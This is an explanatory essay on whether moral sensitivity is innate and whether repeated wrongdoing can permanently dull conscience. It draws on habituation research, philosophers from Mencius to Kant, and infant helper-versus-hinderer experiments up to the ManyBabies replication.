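# Whether Moral Sensitivity Is Innate, and Whether Habituation Can Stop Conscience Responding

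## What do "moral sensitivity", "innate" and "habituation" mean here?

Moral sensitivity is the capacity to notice that a situation raises a moral issue and to respond to it. People have long argued over whether it is innate or learned from those who raise us, and over whether it lasts. People often say that a thief loses sleep over the first theft but not the fiftieth, and many have concluded that repetition wears conscience away, perhaps completely.

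Both questions are hard to answer, partly because their main terms are used loosely. Scientists and philosophers have defined "innate" in more than twenty ways, and evidence that a trait is innate under one definition is often not evidence that it is innate under another. "Habituation" has a precise meaning in research on learning, but much of what people call getting used to wrongdoing may not fit it.

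### Noticing, feeling, judging and acting

The American psychologist James Rest gave moral sensitivity its technical sense in the 1980s, as one of four components of moral action. He defined it as awareness of how one's actions affect other people and of the ways one could respond. The other three components are moral judgement (working out which response is right), moral motivation (ranking moral values above other values) and moral character (the strength and skill to carry out the decision). Rest and his co-workers did not think people go through the four in a fixed order. A person's judgements about what is wrong may well affect what she notices next.

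Rest believed that no moral thought is entirely free of feeling, so he counted an emotional reaction as part of sensitivity. Jordan (2007), in *Taking the First Step Toward a Moral Action*, reviewed researchers' tests and found three definitions in use: recognising a moral issue and reacting to it emotionally, only recognising it, and recognising it and treating it as important. The difference matters for the question about repetition, because people might still recognise a wrong long after it has stopped bothering them. It helps to split Rest's sensitivity into noticing and feeling, and to combine motivation and character as acting. That leaves four things that could change separately: whether people notice the issue, whether they feel anything about it, how they judge it, and what they do.

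Most of the tests that Jordan describes measure whether people notice moral issues. In the Dental Ethical Sensitivity Test, one of the oldest, dental students observe a professional exchange, take the dentist's role and say what they would recommend. Raters then score how well the students noticed issues such as whether the patient understands his condition and can afford the treatment. Third-year students did better than first-years, so training in a field seems to help people notice its moral problems. People also miss many moral issues. After watching a television story about a hit-and-run accident, viewers in another study identified on average fewer than four of the eleven ethical issues that the reporting raised, and fewer than two of the six parties with a stake in them.

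*The independence of James Rest's components of morality* (2013) used records of 385 dental students, with a measure for each component, and found correlations between the components ranging from −.08 to .34. Even at .34, one score accounts for only about 12% of the variation in another. Moral judgement is also a weak predictor of behaviour, explaining 10 to 15% of the variance by Jordan's account. Measurement error weakens correlations and may explain some of these low figures, since the original raters of the sensitivity test agreed so poorly that the researchers had 120 of the portfolios rescored. Low correlations across students also show only that a perceptive person need not be good at moral judgement. Finding out whether one person's feelings can fade while her judgement stays the same would require following the same people over time.

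Jordan opens with a case that looks like such a change. In the 1970s a recall coordinator at Ford reviewed evidence on the Pinto, a small car whose petrol tank ruptured and caught fire when another vehicle hit it from behind at more than 30 miles an hour. He saw photographs of a burnt-out Pinto in which several people had died, and voted against a recall. He later wrote that when he started the job, concern for human life used to wake him at night, but that thinking about people's lives became "a fairly removed, dispassionate process". Jordan presents this as a failure to recognise an issue. The coordinator's words fit a loss of feeling at least as well, and he may also have adopted the company's standard for when a recall was due. We can't tell which explanation is right from one man's recollection.

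### Conscience, guilt and shame

Moral sensitivity can be directed at anybody's conduct, while conscience is the capacity to apply moral standards to one's own, with the unease beforehand and guilt afterwards that come from breaking them. Those standards may be bad ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Conscience* compares conscience to an empty box that can hold any moral content. Its example is Mark Twain's Huckleberry Finn, who feels guilty for helping his friend Jim escape from slavery because the morality he grew up with counts that as robbing Jim's owner. Huck's conscience is working, even though his standards are terrible. If he came to see that slavery was wrong, his guilt would stop without his conscience being damaged. A lack of guilt or unease is therefore poor evidence, on its own, that a person's conscience has stopped working.

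Philosophers disagree about whether feelings such as guilt are part of conscience or only something it produces. If they are part of it, a person who has permanently stopped feeling guilt has lost some of his conscience. If conscience only produces them, it may still lead him to judge his actions wrong, even though he no longer feels guilty. Some writers describe psychopaths in roughly this way, as people whose moral beliefs are often normal but who feel no remorse when they act against them. The definition of conscience above includes the feelings, so it is especially important to ask about the judgement separately.

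Guilt is distress at having done wrong. It focuses on the act and inclines a person to apologise or repair the harm, while shame focuses on the self and inclines a person to hide. *The Influence of Negative Feedback and Social Rank on Feelings of Shame* illustrates the difference by shifting the stress in one sentence, from "I did *that* wrong" to "*I* did that wrong". Psychologists widely use this account, but it has rivals. According to *Reconsidering the Differences Between Shame and Guilt*, guilt involves seeing oneself as able and willing to do harm, and shame involves seeing oneself as unable to live up to one's ideal. On that view, guilt can turn into self-punishment and shame can make a person try harder.

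The psychologists Tangney and Dearing regard guilt as the useful emotion and shame as the destructive one. *Intersubjectivity and interaction as crucial for understanding the moral role of shame* contrasts this view with a claim Tangney herself made with a colleague after studying prisoners, that only the psychopaths among them had no capacity for shame. Shame may therefore also be tied to moral sensitivity. Guilt and shame tend to occur together and, as *The Moralizing Effect* points out, laypeople do not consistently distinguish the two words. A questionnaire that asks people how guilty they felt may therefore partly measure how ashamed they were.

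### Senses of "innate"

In 1991 the behavioural biologist Patrick Bateson counted at least six meanings of "innate": present at birth, due to a genetic difference, adapted by evolution, unchanging during development, shared by the whole species, and not learned. He and the philosopher Matteo Mameli later collected twenty-six definitions and kept eight, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Distinction Between Innate and Acquired Characteristics* (2009) recounts. They rejected definitions that were unclear or that fitted every trait or none. For morality, we need only distinguish four senses: present at birth, unlearned, developing reliably across environments, and predisposed to be learned easily.

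Tests of newborns provide evidence about whether a response is present at birth, which is a narrower question than whether it is innate. Nobody learns the bodily changes of puberty, yet they begin more than a decade after birth. Bateson's work on imprinting in young birds showed that a trait can appear very early and still depend on particular features of the surroundings.

The classic evidence that a behaviour is unlearned comes from deprivation experiments, in which researchers raised animals in isolation and observed what developed anyway. Doing this to children would be unethical, so researchers can only test infants before they have had much chance to learn, or compare what children know with what their surroundings could have taught them. The philosopher Muhammad Ali Khalidi bases his definition on that comparison, calling a mental capacity innate to the degree that it goes beyond the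 information in the experience that triggers it.

The natural way to test whether a moral response develops reliably is to compare children across cultures and kinds of upbringing. But a belief can be universal and still be learned. The philosopher Stephen Stich pointed out that everybody comes to believe that water quenches thirst, presumably because everybody drinks. If every society punishes unprovoked assault, children everywhere could learn in the same ordinary way that it is wrong. A trait can also develop reliably despite changes in one part of the environment while depending on another part. Male cowbirds develop much the same song whatever other males they hear, but their courtship of females shapes it considerably. Similarly, a moral response might develop without explicit teaching and still depend on affectionate care.

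Birdsong also shows that some behaviour falls between learned and unlearned. The philosopher Elliott Sober describes birds that sing their species' song even if they grow up in silence, birds that must practise with a tutor of their own species, and birds that sing their species' song only after hearing some song, no matter which. The third kind needs to hear a song but doesn't copy it. A child might likewise need company, but not lessons, to develop a sense of fairness. A more modest claim is that children do learn moral rules, but unusually easily. One could test this by teaching children a rule against hurting people and an arbitrary rule about clothing with equal care, and seeing whether they learn the first from fewer examples.

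Twin studies estimate heritability, the share of the differences between people in a population that is associated with genetic differences. This is distinct from innateness in any of the senses above. Having one head is innate, for example, but heritability doesn't apply to it because people don't differ in how many heads they have. A finding that proneness to guilt is partly heritable would help explain why some people in the population studied feel more guilt than others, but it would not show whether people have to learn the capacity for guilt.

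People can easily slide from one sense of "innate" to another, and scientific training does not seem to prevent this. In questionnaires about birdsong, Joshua Knobe and Richard Samuels (2013) found scientists as ready as laypeople to call a trait innate because it was fixed, typical of the species, or useful. They also found that people are less willing to call a behaviour innate if it is morally bad. The sample of scientists was fairly small, but the second finding is a reason to be wary of claims that human kindness is inborn and cruelty is taught.

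Bateson advised dropping the word "innate" and saying what one means. That is difficult in a debate that has used the term for centuries, so the word needs a fixed meaning. Here, a trait is innate if it develops reliably without the person having to learn it from relevant experience, whether or not it is present at birth. Nativists hold that some moral capacity or content is innate in this sense, and empiricists deny it. An innate trait in this sense could still be lost later. Mameli and Bateson list resistance to environmental influence during development and resistance to it afterwards as separate properties, and a trait can have one without the other.

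### Habituation and its look-alikes

Habituation is the decline of a response when a stimulus is repeated, unless tired muscles or dulled sense organs explain the decline. Translators also use the word for a different idea, Aristotle's view that people acquire a character by repeatedly acting in a certain way. Richard Thompson and Alden Spencer listed nine features of habituation in 1966. Rankin, Abrams and colleagues updated the list in *Habituation revisited* in 2009 and added a tenth.

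The decline usually follows a negative exponential curve, according to Florida State University's *Characteristics of Habituation*, a summary of the 1966 list. One way to write such a curve is

R(n) = R∞ + (R₁ − R∞) · e^(−k(n−1))

where R(n) is the response to the nth presentation, R₁ the first response, R∞ the level at which the decline stops, and k its speed. Suppose the first response is 100, the floor is 20 and k is 0.5. The second response is then about 69, the fifth about 31 and the tenth about 21. The floor may be zero or well above it, so a steep early fall says little about whether the response would ever vanish.

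If the stimulus stays away for a while, the response comes back at least in part, which is called spontaneous recovery. The decline is also fairly specific to the stimulus. A different stimulus still gets a response, though some of the decline carries over to similar stimuli. An unrelated event can also restore the response to the original stimulus, which is called dishabituation. In an example from *Habituation and Sensitization in Vertebrates*, a cat that has stopped reacting to a bell reacts to it again after a mouse runs past.

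The rest of the list bears on how far the decline can go. Responses to weak stimuli habituate faster than responses to strong ones, and responses to very intense stimuli may not habituate noticeably at all. Each new round of repetition after a recovery tends to produce a faster decline. Repetition can still have effects after the response has reached its lowest level, such as delaying recovery. Rankin and colleagues added one feature, long-term habituation, in which some of the decline lasts for hours, days or weeks. *Context-Specific Habituation* (Dissegna, Turatto and Chiandetti, 2021) reviews evidence that a response habituated in one setting may still occur in another.

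These features distinguish habituation from fatigue, because a habituated animal still reacts to something new, while an exhausted one reacts weakly to everything. A similar check can rule out satiation. Lloyd, Medina and colleagues (2014) report in *Habituation of reinforcer effectiveness* that laboratory animals work less and less within a session to switch on a light, which can't fill them up as food does.

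Extinction is harder to distinguish from habituation, and early researchers sometimes used the word "extinction" for habituation. In extinction, a response the animal learned from some consequence weakens once that consequence stops. Habituation typically concerns responses that needed no such learning. *The Neurobiology of Behavior and Its Applicability for Animal Welfare* adds that animals can get used to a frightening noise without losing the capacity for fear. The same distinction between a response and the capacity behind it applies throughout the question about conscience.

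A change of belief or standard is different from habituation. A person who learns that an act harms nobody, or who starts comparing it with worse acts, may still respond as strongly as before to whatever they still think is wrong.

### A clerk who falsifies expenses

Suppose a clerk claims £40 every Friday for a taxi he did not take. The first claim keeps him awake, but by the fortieth he feels nothing. His feeling may have habituated, but he may also have found an excuse, such as that the firm underpays him. The psychologist Albert Bandura used the term "moral disengagement" for such justifications, which stop a person condemning himself without changing his moral standard. The clerk's standard may instead have shifted because his colleagues claim far more. He may now fill in the form without thinking because it has become routine. Or he may have lost sleep mostly because he feared the auditors,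 who never came.

| What has changed | His view of a stranger who does the same | After three months without claims | What would bring the unease back |
|---|---|---|---|
| The feeling has weakened through habituation | Wrong | Some unease returns, then fades faster than the first time | Time, a different kind of dishonesty, perhaps a new workplace |
| He has an excuse | Wrong, unless the excuse covers the stranger too | Little returns while the excuse holds | A pay rise that removes the excuse |
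| His standard has moved | Acceptable | Little returns | Something that moves the standard back |
| He acts from mere habit | Wrong, once somebody asks | He may notice again, because the routine has lapsed | Having to stop and describe what he is claiming |
| He has stopped expecting punishment | Could be either | Fear may return, guilt need not | News of an audit |

Real cases will be mixtures, and some observations fit several rows. If the clerk sleeps badly the night after the firm sacks a colleague for fraud, the shock may have dishabituated his guilt or merely revived his fear. If he starts claiming larger sums, guilt may no longer be holding him back. But Lloyd and colleagues argue that rewards also lose their effect with repetition, so he may be claiming £80 because £40 no longer excites him.

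Applying habituation to the clerk goes slightly beyond the standard research. Lloyd and colleagues note that most of the work behind the ten features concerns a stimulus that comes before the response and triggers it. The clerk, however, produces the stimulus himself and can stop doing so.

The clerk must also have felt some guilt at the start. If a researcher compared clerks who had made false claims for a year with clerks who had made only one, the first group might feel much less guilt even if nobody had changed, because the clerks who felt guiltiest had stopped after a week or two. Only measuring the same clerks repeatedly can rule that out. It is not enough to measure them while the claims continue. The review *Habituation: It's not what you think it is* argues that decline during repetition is a poor measure of habituation and that researchers need a common test to compare its size.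 For the clerks, this would mean presenting them all with the same false claim some time after the run of false claims has ended.

The loss is temporary if the clerk's unease returns after a long holiday, in a new job, or when he considers stealing from a colleague's coat. For the loss to be permanent, the unease would have to stay absent in all these situations for years, while he still noticed the dishonesty, judged it wrong and had no excuse for it. It would also matter whether he had stopped feeling uneasy only about cheating on expenses or about wrongdoing in general. Permanent loss is harder to establish than to rule out, since one pang of guilt proves that the capacity survived, while a year without guilt might only mean that recovery is slow. None of the ten features of habituation describes a response that never returns, so a decline in unease is not enough to show that conscience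 has gone for good.

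## What have philosophers said about whether conscience is inborn and whether it can be lost?

Philosophers argued about whether conscience is inborn and whether people can lose it long before anyone tested infants or offenders. Those who thought it inborn had to explain why some people seem to have none, and many blamed bad habits or customs. Their opponents thought that such people had never had an inborn conscience.

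### Mencius and Xunzi on human nature

Mencius, a Chinese philosopher of the fourth century BCE, imagines a person who suddenly sees a small child about to fall into a well. He says anybody would feel alarm and dismay, and not because they wanted to please the child's parents, earn the neighbours' praise or avoid hearing the child scream. The sight has to be sudden because a person with time to think might find a selfish reason to care. Mencius claims only that everybody would feel this alarm, not that everybody would run to help.

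Mencius regards this sympathy as one of four seeds of virtue. Sympathy can grow into humanity, shame into righteousness, deference into proper observance of ritual, and a sense of right and wrong into wisdom. He thinks people are born with these seeds as surely as they are born with four limbs, but must develop them.

Mencius's example of people's alarm at seeing a child about to fall into a well is better evidence against the view that people are purely selfish than for the view that sympathy is innate. An adult who gasps at the sight has had decades to learn that wells are dangerous and children are precious. Mencius also says that anyone without this feeling could not be a person. This makes his claim too easy to defend, since he could dismiss any counterexample as not really human.

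Mencius explains why many people are bad, even though they started with some goodness, by describing Ox Mountain, a once wooded hill near the capital of the state of Qi. People cut down the trees, and when rain and dew brought up new shoots, cattle and sheep ate them. The hill became so bare that people assumed nothing had ever grown there. Mencius thinks a person's goodness can be lost in the same way. A night's rest restores some of it, but the person's conduct the next day damages it again. Once rest can no longer make up for the damage, the person is not far from an animal, and others wrongly conclude that the person never had any goodness.

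Mencius gives an early account of repetition wearing conscience down, in which conscience recovers during a pause, as a response does in the modern description of habituation. But he is describing damage to a person's whole character, not a weaker response to one stimulus. He thought work could have a similar influence. He says arrow makers are not naturally less humane than shield makers, but they spend their days worrying that their arrows will fail to wound anyone, so people should choose a trade carefully.

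Mencius seems to have thought that recovery was usually possible. He describes learning as a search for one's lost heart, and says that anything will grow if it gets the right nourishment. He doesn't say in the story of the mountain whether grazing could eventually destroy all the roots.

Xunzi replied to Mencius in *The Nature of Man is Evil*, in the third century BCE, that people are born wanting gain and comfort and envying one another, and that these desires lead to strife if unrestrained. He counted as nature only what nobody can learn or work for, so good conduct, which people have to learn, was not part of it. A hungry man who lets his elders eat first, for instance, is acting against his natural feelings. Mencius had argued that people's ability to learn goodness shows that they are good by nature. Xunzi thought it shows only that they can acquire goodness, as crooked wood becomes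 straight when a carpenter steams and bends it.

Xunzi also asks us to imagine taking away rulers, laws and punishments. He says the strong would rob the weak and the whole country would be in chaos in an instant. He may be right about the chaos, but it would not prove his claim that human nature is bad. A few violent people could cause it, and frightened people may rob others despite feeling sympathy for them.

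Mencius and Xunzi disagree partly about the meaning of *xing*, the word translated as "nature". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that a manuscript from a tomb of about 300 BCE defines it much as Xunzi does, as the inborn characteristics that all members of a species share, so Mencius's usage may have been the unusual one. Xunzi also thought that any man in the street has the capacity to become a sage, although not everyone makes the effort. *Xunzi and Mencius Meld*, a discussion of that passage, raises the question of what he still disagrees with Mencius about.

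Mencius and Xunzi still disagree about motivation. Mencius thinks that untrained people already feel some pull towards helping others, while Xunzi credits them with little more than the ability to learn. Xunzi therefore has to explain how goodness could have arisen if people are bad by nature and no god supplies it, a problem Chenyang Li tries to solve in *Xunzi on the Origin of Goodness*. Xunzi says that ancient sage-kings invented the rules of proper conduct, but the sage-kings had the same nature as everybody else.

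### Aristotle on people who feel no regret

In Book VII of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle compares two people who overindulge in bodily pleasures. The weak-willed person thinks he shouldn't, gives in to his appetite, and tends to regret it afterwards. The other, whom Aristotle calls self-indulgent, believes he should always pursue the pleasure in front of him, so he stands by his choice and doesn't regret it. Aristotle likens the weak-willed person to a city that has good laws but ignores them, and the self-indulgent person to a city that applies bad laws.

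Aristotle calls the self-indulgent man incurable. Reasoning about what to do has to start from some view of what is worth pursuing, as a proof in mathematics starts from its hypotheses. Vice destroys that starting point, and argument cannot supply a new one. Aristotle therefore rejects the argument that the self-indulgent man should be easier to reform than the weak-willed man because he acts on a belief and could be argued out of it, whereas the weak-willed man already agrees with his critics and does wrong anyway. He compares the self-indulgent man's badness to consumption, which is permanent, and the weak-willed man's to epilepsy, which comes and goes.

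The self-indulgent man's standard has changed and his feelings agree with it, so Aristotle is not describing a conscience gone numb. The man is "not given to remorse" in the translation in Toronto Metropolitan University's *Incontinence compared with vice and virtue*, and "not apt to repent" in another. He feels no regret because he sees nothing wrong, and Aristotle adds that vice is unaware of itself.

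In Book III of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle discusses whether people are responsible for their characters and whether unjust people can change. He says they were free at first not to become unjust, but now cannot be otherwise. He compares them to a man who could have stayed healthy but fell ill by ignoring his doctors, and can't get well just by wishing to. He also compares them to someone who has thrown a stone and can't call it back. The stone comparison suggests that unjust people can't change, but the illness comparison suggests that some might, since some sick people recover with treatment.

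Aristotle is less pessimistic elsewhere. In the *Categories* he says that if others lead a bad man into a better way of life, he might improve slightly, and that a slight improvement could in time become a complete change. In Book IX of the *Ethics* he says that bad people are full of regret. Perhaps he thought that few people are as thoroughly bad as the self-indulgent man of Book VII. If so, he would have considered permanent loss of regret possible but rare.

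### The seared conscience and Aquinas's answer

The best-known image of a ruined conscience comes from the New Testament's First Letter to Timothy, which warns against hypocritical teachers whose conscience is "seared with a hot iron" (King James Version). Readers have often taken this to mean that the teachers no longer feel guilt, as burnt flesh no longer feels pain. But the Greek verb can also refer to branding, as slaves and criminals were branded. On that reading, the teachers bear a mark of guilt or of the master they serve, and the verse leaves open what they feel. The Letter to the Ephesians is clearer, describing people who are "past feeling" and have given themselves over to vice.

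The thirteenth-century theologian Thomas Aquinas thought that people could lose part of their moral knowledge but not all of it. He used the word "synderesis" for the mind's lasting grasp of the first principles of morality, the most general being that we should do good and avoid evil. By "conscience" he meant the act of applying moral knowledge to a particular case. Suppose a man finds a purse. He knows that he shouldn't wrong others, he sees that keeping the purse would wrong its owner, and he concludes that he should return it. Synderesis supplies the first step, but the man can still go wrong at the second or fail to draw the conclusion.

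In his *Disputed Questions on Truth*, Aquinas argues that synderesis can never be extinguished, because it belongs to the nature of a rational soul. But people can be unable to use it, either because bodily injury has deprived them of reason altogether or because strong desire or a settled vice stops them applying general moral principles to what they are about to do. Aquinas argues that heretics feel no remorse for their unbelief because, although they still think it wrong to disbelieve what God has said, they don't accept that God said the things they reject.

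The *Summa Theologiae* adds a level of more specific rules, such as the one against theft, between the first principles and the particular act. Aquinas says bad arguments, vicious customs or corrupt habits can erase these rules from people's hearts. For example, he cites Julius Caesar as saying that the ancient Germans did not think theft wrong. But Caesar wrote that they saw no disgrace in robberies committed outside their own tribe's borders, so they may have had a rule against theft and not applied it to outsiders.

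So synderesis, as Aquinas describes it, guarantees very little. A man could murder without guilt and still have his synderesis intact if he accepted that we should do good and avoid evil but thought this murder was good, or did not think about it at all.

### Locke's argument and Leibniz's reply

John Locke argued that no moral rules are innate, because people can break them without remorse. In *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding* (1690), he says that nobody could break such rules "with confidence and serenity" if they were innate. He points to soldiers sacking a town, who rob, rape and murder with no sign of conscience once they are free from punishment and censure. He adds that whole nations, some of them highly civilised, have left unwanted infants outdoors to die and had no more qualms about it than about conceiving them.

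He anticipates the objection that people often break rules they know. He admits that this is a fair point about individuals, particularly if they show some shame or fear. But he finds it inconceivable that a whole nation would openly reject a rule that all its members knew for certain to be a law. He does not think conscience helps his opponents either, because it is only a person's opinion of his own conduct, and some people conscientiously do what others conscientiously avoid.

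Locke's infanticide argument is stronger than his argument about soldiers, because what soldiers do during a sack is little evidence of what they feel a year later. Both arguments also assume that somebody who knows a rule will feel uneasy about breaking it, which seems doubtful, since noticing, feeling and judging can each occur without the others. Even if a nation has no trace of a rule, its members could have lost something innate.

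Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz argues in his *New Essays on Human Understanding*, a dialogue that answers Locke chapter by chapter, that moral knowledge is innate in the way arithmetic is. He finished the book around 1704, the year Locke died, but it appeared only in 1765. In his view, people can find moral knowledge in their own minds, but they may never have looked. God has also given them instincts that push them towards some of what reason requires. These instincts do not force anyone to act, and passions can resist them, prejudices can obscure them, and customs can distort them. Leibniz adds that people would dispute Euclid's proofs too if geometry conflicted with their interests as much as morality does.

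Leibniz's appeal to custom answers the claim that innate rules would have to appear in everyone, but it risks making nativism impossible to refute. He can explain remorse as the instinct working and a lack of remorse as custom obscuring it.

Locke anticipated the defence that custom can obscure innate principles, and he gave two replies. First, it gives up the main argument for innate principles, which was that everybody agrees on them. Nativists who discount everyone corrupted by custom count only the people who agree with them, which Locke calls "a short cut to infallibility". His second reply is more useful because it contains a test. If custom obscures innate principles, they should be clearest in the people it has affected least, such as young children. Locke thought anyone could see that they were not.

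Leibniz rejects the test because he thinks innate truths appear only when people pay attention to them, and children mostly attend to their bodily needs. Custom has corrupted children less than adults, but education has also done less to make them attentive. This may be a reasonable defense of innate abstract principles, which babies aren't expected to state. It is a poor defense of innate instincts, because instincts are supposed to work without reflection. If neither indifferent adults nor indifferent children count as evidence against an instinct, it is hard to see what evidence would.

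Leibniz offers some positive evidence. He says that people with cruel customs still show a good sense of justice in other matters, and that most of mankind condemns most wicked practices. These claims could have turned out false, which would have counted against his view. But Locke can explain them without anything innate. He says that no society holds together without rules of justice, and that even robbers have to keep faith with one another.

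Nativists can make the reply testable by saying in advance what obscures a moral response and what should bring it back. We can't tell from the bareness of Mencius's mountain whether trees once grew there, but we could fence out the cattle and see what comes up. Similarly, if nativists are right, people who leave a society that abandons infants should come to condemn the practice more easily than they pick up an arbitrary new rule. It should also be harder to teach children to accept cruelty than to teach them to object to it. If neither prediction held, and young children showed no sign of the response before anyone could have taught it to them, it would be unreasonable to keep blaming custom. So Locke has a good case against innate moral rules that are fully formed and that everyone is aware of, but not against innate dispositions that experience can strengthen or suppress.

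### Hutcheson's moral sense and Smith on infanticide

Francis Hutcheson, an Irish philosopher who later taught in Glasgow, agreed with Locke that people have no innate ideas or principles. In his *Inquiry into the Original of Our Ideas of Beauty and Virtue* (1725), he argued that they have a moral sense instead. Just as a person can see red without innate knowledge of colours, people approve of kindness when they come across it without being born with a rule about it.

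Hutcheson argues mainly that self-interest cannot explain this approval. A fertile field and a generous friend may benefit us equally, but we feel differently about them. We admire kind people who lived long ago and can do nothing for us, and we despise a traitor even if our side gains from his treachery. Like the example of the child at the well, this shows that people aren't purely selfish, but they may still have learned to admire kindness.

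He also answers Locke's examples of strange customs. People who approve of a terrible practice generally believe that it does some good, so their moral sense may be working from false beliefs. Nobody takes people's absurd opinions as proof that they lack reason, he says, so absurd practices based on those opinions shouldn't be taken as proof that they lack a moral sense. This argument works well for a people who abandon infants because they believe that the rest would otherwise starve, but not for Locke's soldiers, who can hardly believe that their looting serves the common good.

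Hutcheson's student Adam Smith examined infanticide in *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759) to see how much custom can lead people to accept. He guessed that the practice began in extreme poverty, when parents could not feed a child or had to abandon it to escape an enemy. The ancient Greeks continued it long after they had lost that excuse, and Smith attributed even Plato's and Aristotle's acceptance of it to long custom. He concluded that if custom can sanction infanticide, it can sanction almost any particular practice, however bad.

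But he thought that custom could not corrupt people's moral feelings in general, because no society could last a moment if people usually treated one another as the Greeks treated unwanted infants. This argument resembles Locke's explanation of why robbers keep faith and has the same limitation. It shows that a society needs some moral standards to survive, but those standards could be learned.

Smith also says that people who grow up amid violence and injustice keep some sense that such conduct is improper but lose all sense of how dreadful it is, and come to regard it as the way of the world. This is closer to a numb conscience than anything in Aristotle, because some of the judgement remains after much of the feeling has gone. But Smith offers it as an observation, and doesn't compare these people with others or follow them over time.

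### Kant's inner judge

Immanuel Kant denied that anyone can lose their conscience. In *The Metaphysics of Morals* (1797), he describes it as an inner judge that follows a person like his shadow. The person can stun himself or put himself to sleep with pleasures and distractions, but from time to time he wakes up and hears it. In extreme depravity he may stop heeding it, but he still can't help hearing it. Kant thinks that when people say somebody has no conscience, they mean that he ignores it.

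Kant argues that a being with no conscience could not hold itself to any duty, so it could not even have a duty to acquire a conscience. Anybody who has duties must therefore already have one. This argument does not rest on observing wrongdoers. Kant similarly says that a person with no moral feeling at all would be morally dead and no different from an animal.

If Kant is right about this, his argument shows what a person needs in order to have duties, but not that every human being meets the condition, or that those who meet it now always will. A man who never felt or judged that he had done wrong might be a human being without duties, though Kant would find that strange. Kant does make a prediction about experience when he claims that a stunned conscience wakes up from time to time. But he sets no limit on how long it can sleep, so a murderer who has felt nothing for thirty years would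 not prove him wrong.

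## Do babies tell helpful acts from harmful ones before they could have learned to?

Psychologists test whether babies tell helpful acts from harmful ones by recording what they look at and reach for. In 2007, an experiment with a toy hill seemed to show that babies prefer helpful characters, and so to disprove Locke's untested conviction that young children show no innate moral principles. Attempts to repeat the experiment have had mixed results, and the largest found no such preference.

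### The hill experiment

In *Social evaluation by preverbal infants*, Hamlin, Wynn and Bloom (2007) showed six- and ten-month-old babies a live puppet show whose characters were simple shapes with googly eyes. One, the climber, tried twice to get up a hill and fell back each time. On its third attempt, either a helper bumped it up to the top or a hinderer bumped it down to the bottom. The researchers repeated both versions until the babies habituated, to make sure they had taken in what happened. An experimenter then put the helper and the hinderer within reach and noted which one the baby went for.

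All 12 of the six-month-olds chose the helper, as did 14 of the 16 ten-month-olds.

To check whether the babies just liked shapes that push things uphill, the researchers replaced the climber with an object that had no eyes and never moved by itself. The shapes pushed this object in the same way, but the babies showed no preference between them. A third experiment added a neutral character that neither helped nor hindered. Babies tended to choose the helper over the neutral character, and the neutral character over the hinderer, so they seemed to be both drawn to helping and put off by hindering.

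The babies had nothing at stake in whether the climber reached the top. Hamlin, Wynn and Bloom argue, in a passage quoted by the science journalist Jason Goldman, that this gives the babies' choices one crucial part of a real moral judgement. According to HealthDay's *Babies Identify and Prefer Helpful People*, they also concluded that the ability to evaluate others in this way is "universal and unlearned". That conclusion went well beyond their evidence, because the main experiment had 28 babies, and even the youngest had spent six months with adults who fed them, picked them up and fetched things for them.

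### Did the babies just like bouncing?

In the original show, the climber bounced when it reached the top, as if pleased. Damian Scarf and colleagues at the University of Otago argued in 2012 that babies might have enjoyed the bouncing and reached for whichever character they had seen with it. When the researchers made the climber bounce at the bottom of the hill instead, after the hinderer had pushed it down, babies tended to choose the hinderer. When it bounced in both places, the babies showed no clear preference.

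Hamlin (2015) replied in *The case for social evaluation in preverbal infants* that Scarf's result was due to the climber's eyes, which didn't point steadily up the hill. Babies may not have understood that the climber wanted to reach the top, in which case a push upwards would not have looked like help. She found that babies preferred the helper when the climber gazed uphill, but not when its eyes were loose.

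Hamlin's result is hard to explain if babies care only about bouncing. Loose eyes would explain why Scarf's babies had no preference for the helper, but not why they chose the hinderer when the bouncing came at the bottom. Both sides may be partly right. Babies might follow the climber's goal when they can see what it is, and otherwise respond to whatever else is lively and pleasant.

Hamlin and Wynn had also found the preference in 2011 using two scenes without a hill. In one, a puppet struggled to open a box, and another puppet either helped it or slammed the lid. In the other, a puppet dropped its ball, and another either gave it back or ran off with it. These results make it less likely that the preference comes from a quirk of the hill scene, although they came from the same researchers.

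### How much twelve babies can show

In 2018, Francesco Margoni and Luca Surian combined the available studies in a meta-analysis. On average, 68% of infants and toddlers preferred the character who behaved well, where 50% would mean no preference. Journals are more likely to publish studies that find an effect, and when Margoni and Surian corrected for this, the figure fell to 64%.

The 2007 results were much more extreme. If 64% of infants truly prefer helpers, the chance that 12 out of 12 choose the helper is

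0.64¹² ≈ 0.0047

or about once in 200 such studies. At least 14 out of 16 would do so about once in 26 studies, and both results together would occur about once in 5,600. The original show may have produced a much stronger preference than later versions did. Or the babies' choices may have lined up partly by luck, and the study became famous because they did. Neither explanation requires anyone to have cheated, since many laboratories run small studies and the striking ones attract the most notice.

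Small samples also exaggerate modest effects. With 12 babies, at least 10 must choose the helper for the result to be statistically significant by the usual standard. If 64% of all babies prefer the helper, only about 14% of such studies will reach that threshold, and in those studies at least 83% of the babies will have chosen the helper. The other 86% of studies will fail to detect the preference. A four-in-five chance of detecting it would require about 100 babies.

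So mixed results from small replications are roughly what we should expect if the preference is real but modest. We might also see them if there were no preference and many failures went unpublished. Choosing between these explanations requires a much larger study.

### The ManyBabies replication

ManyBabies is a consortium of developmental psychologists who run the same experiment in many laboratories at once. Its fourth project repeated the hill experiment, with Hamlin as senior author. The researchers preregistered the study, publicly committing to their methods before collecting data, and reported the results in *Infants’ Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers* (2025). They tested 1,018 babies in 37 laboratories on five continents. The analysis included 567 of them, aged between five and a half and ten and a half months.

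Of the babies who saw a climber, 49.34% chose the helper. In the control condition, where an inanimate object replaced the climber, 55.85% chose the character that pushed it up. Neither figure differed reliably from 50% or from the other.

If 64% of babies truly preferred the helper, chance would not plausibly explain this result. Even a sample of 250 babies would produce a figure as low as 49% less than once in 100,000 attempts. The exclusion of 451 babies, 44% of those tested, is a more reasonable concern, but it could hide a substantial preference only if those babies would have chosen the helper much more often than the babies who were included.

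The researchers concluded, for the hill experiment only, that the preference is weaker than earlier studies suggested, develops later, or is absent. Reinecke (2025), in *Are babies moral blank slates*, points out that the babies watched a video of digital characters, not a live show. A video ensures that every laboratory presents the same events, but babies may pay less attention to it. They also have to recognise the object within their reach as a character from the screen. Reinecke quotes Michael Frank, the founder of ManyBabies, who warned against concluding too quickly that the original finding and its successful replications were wrong.

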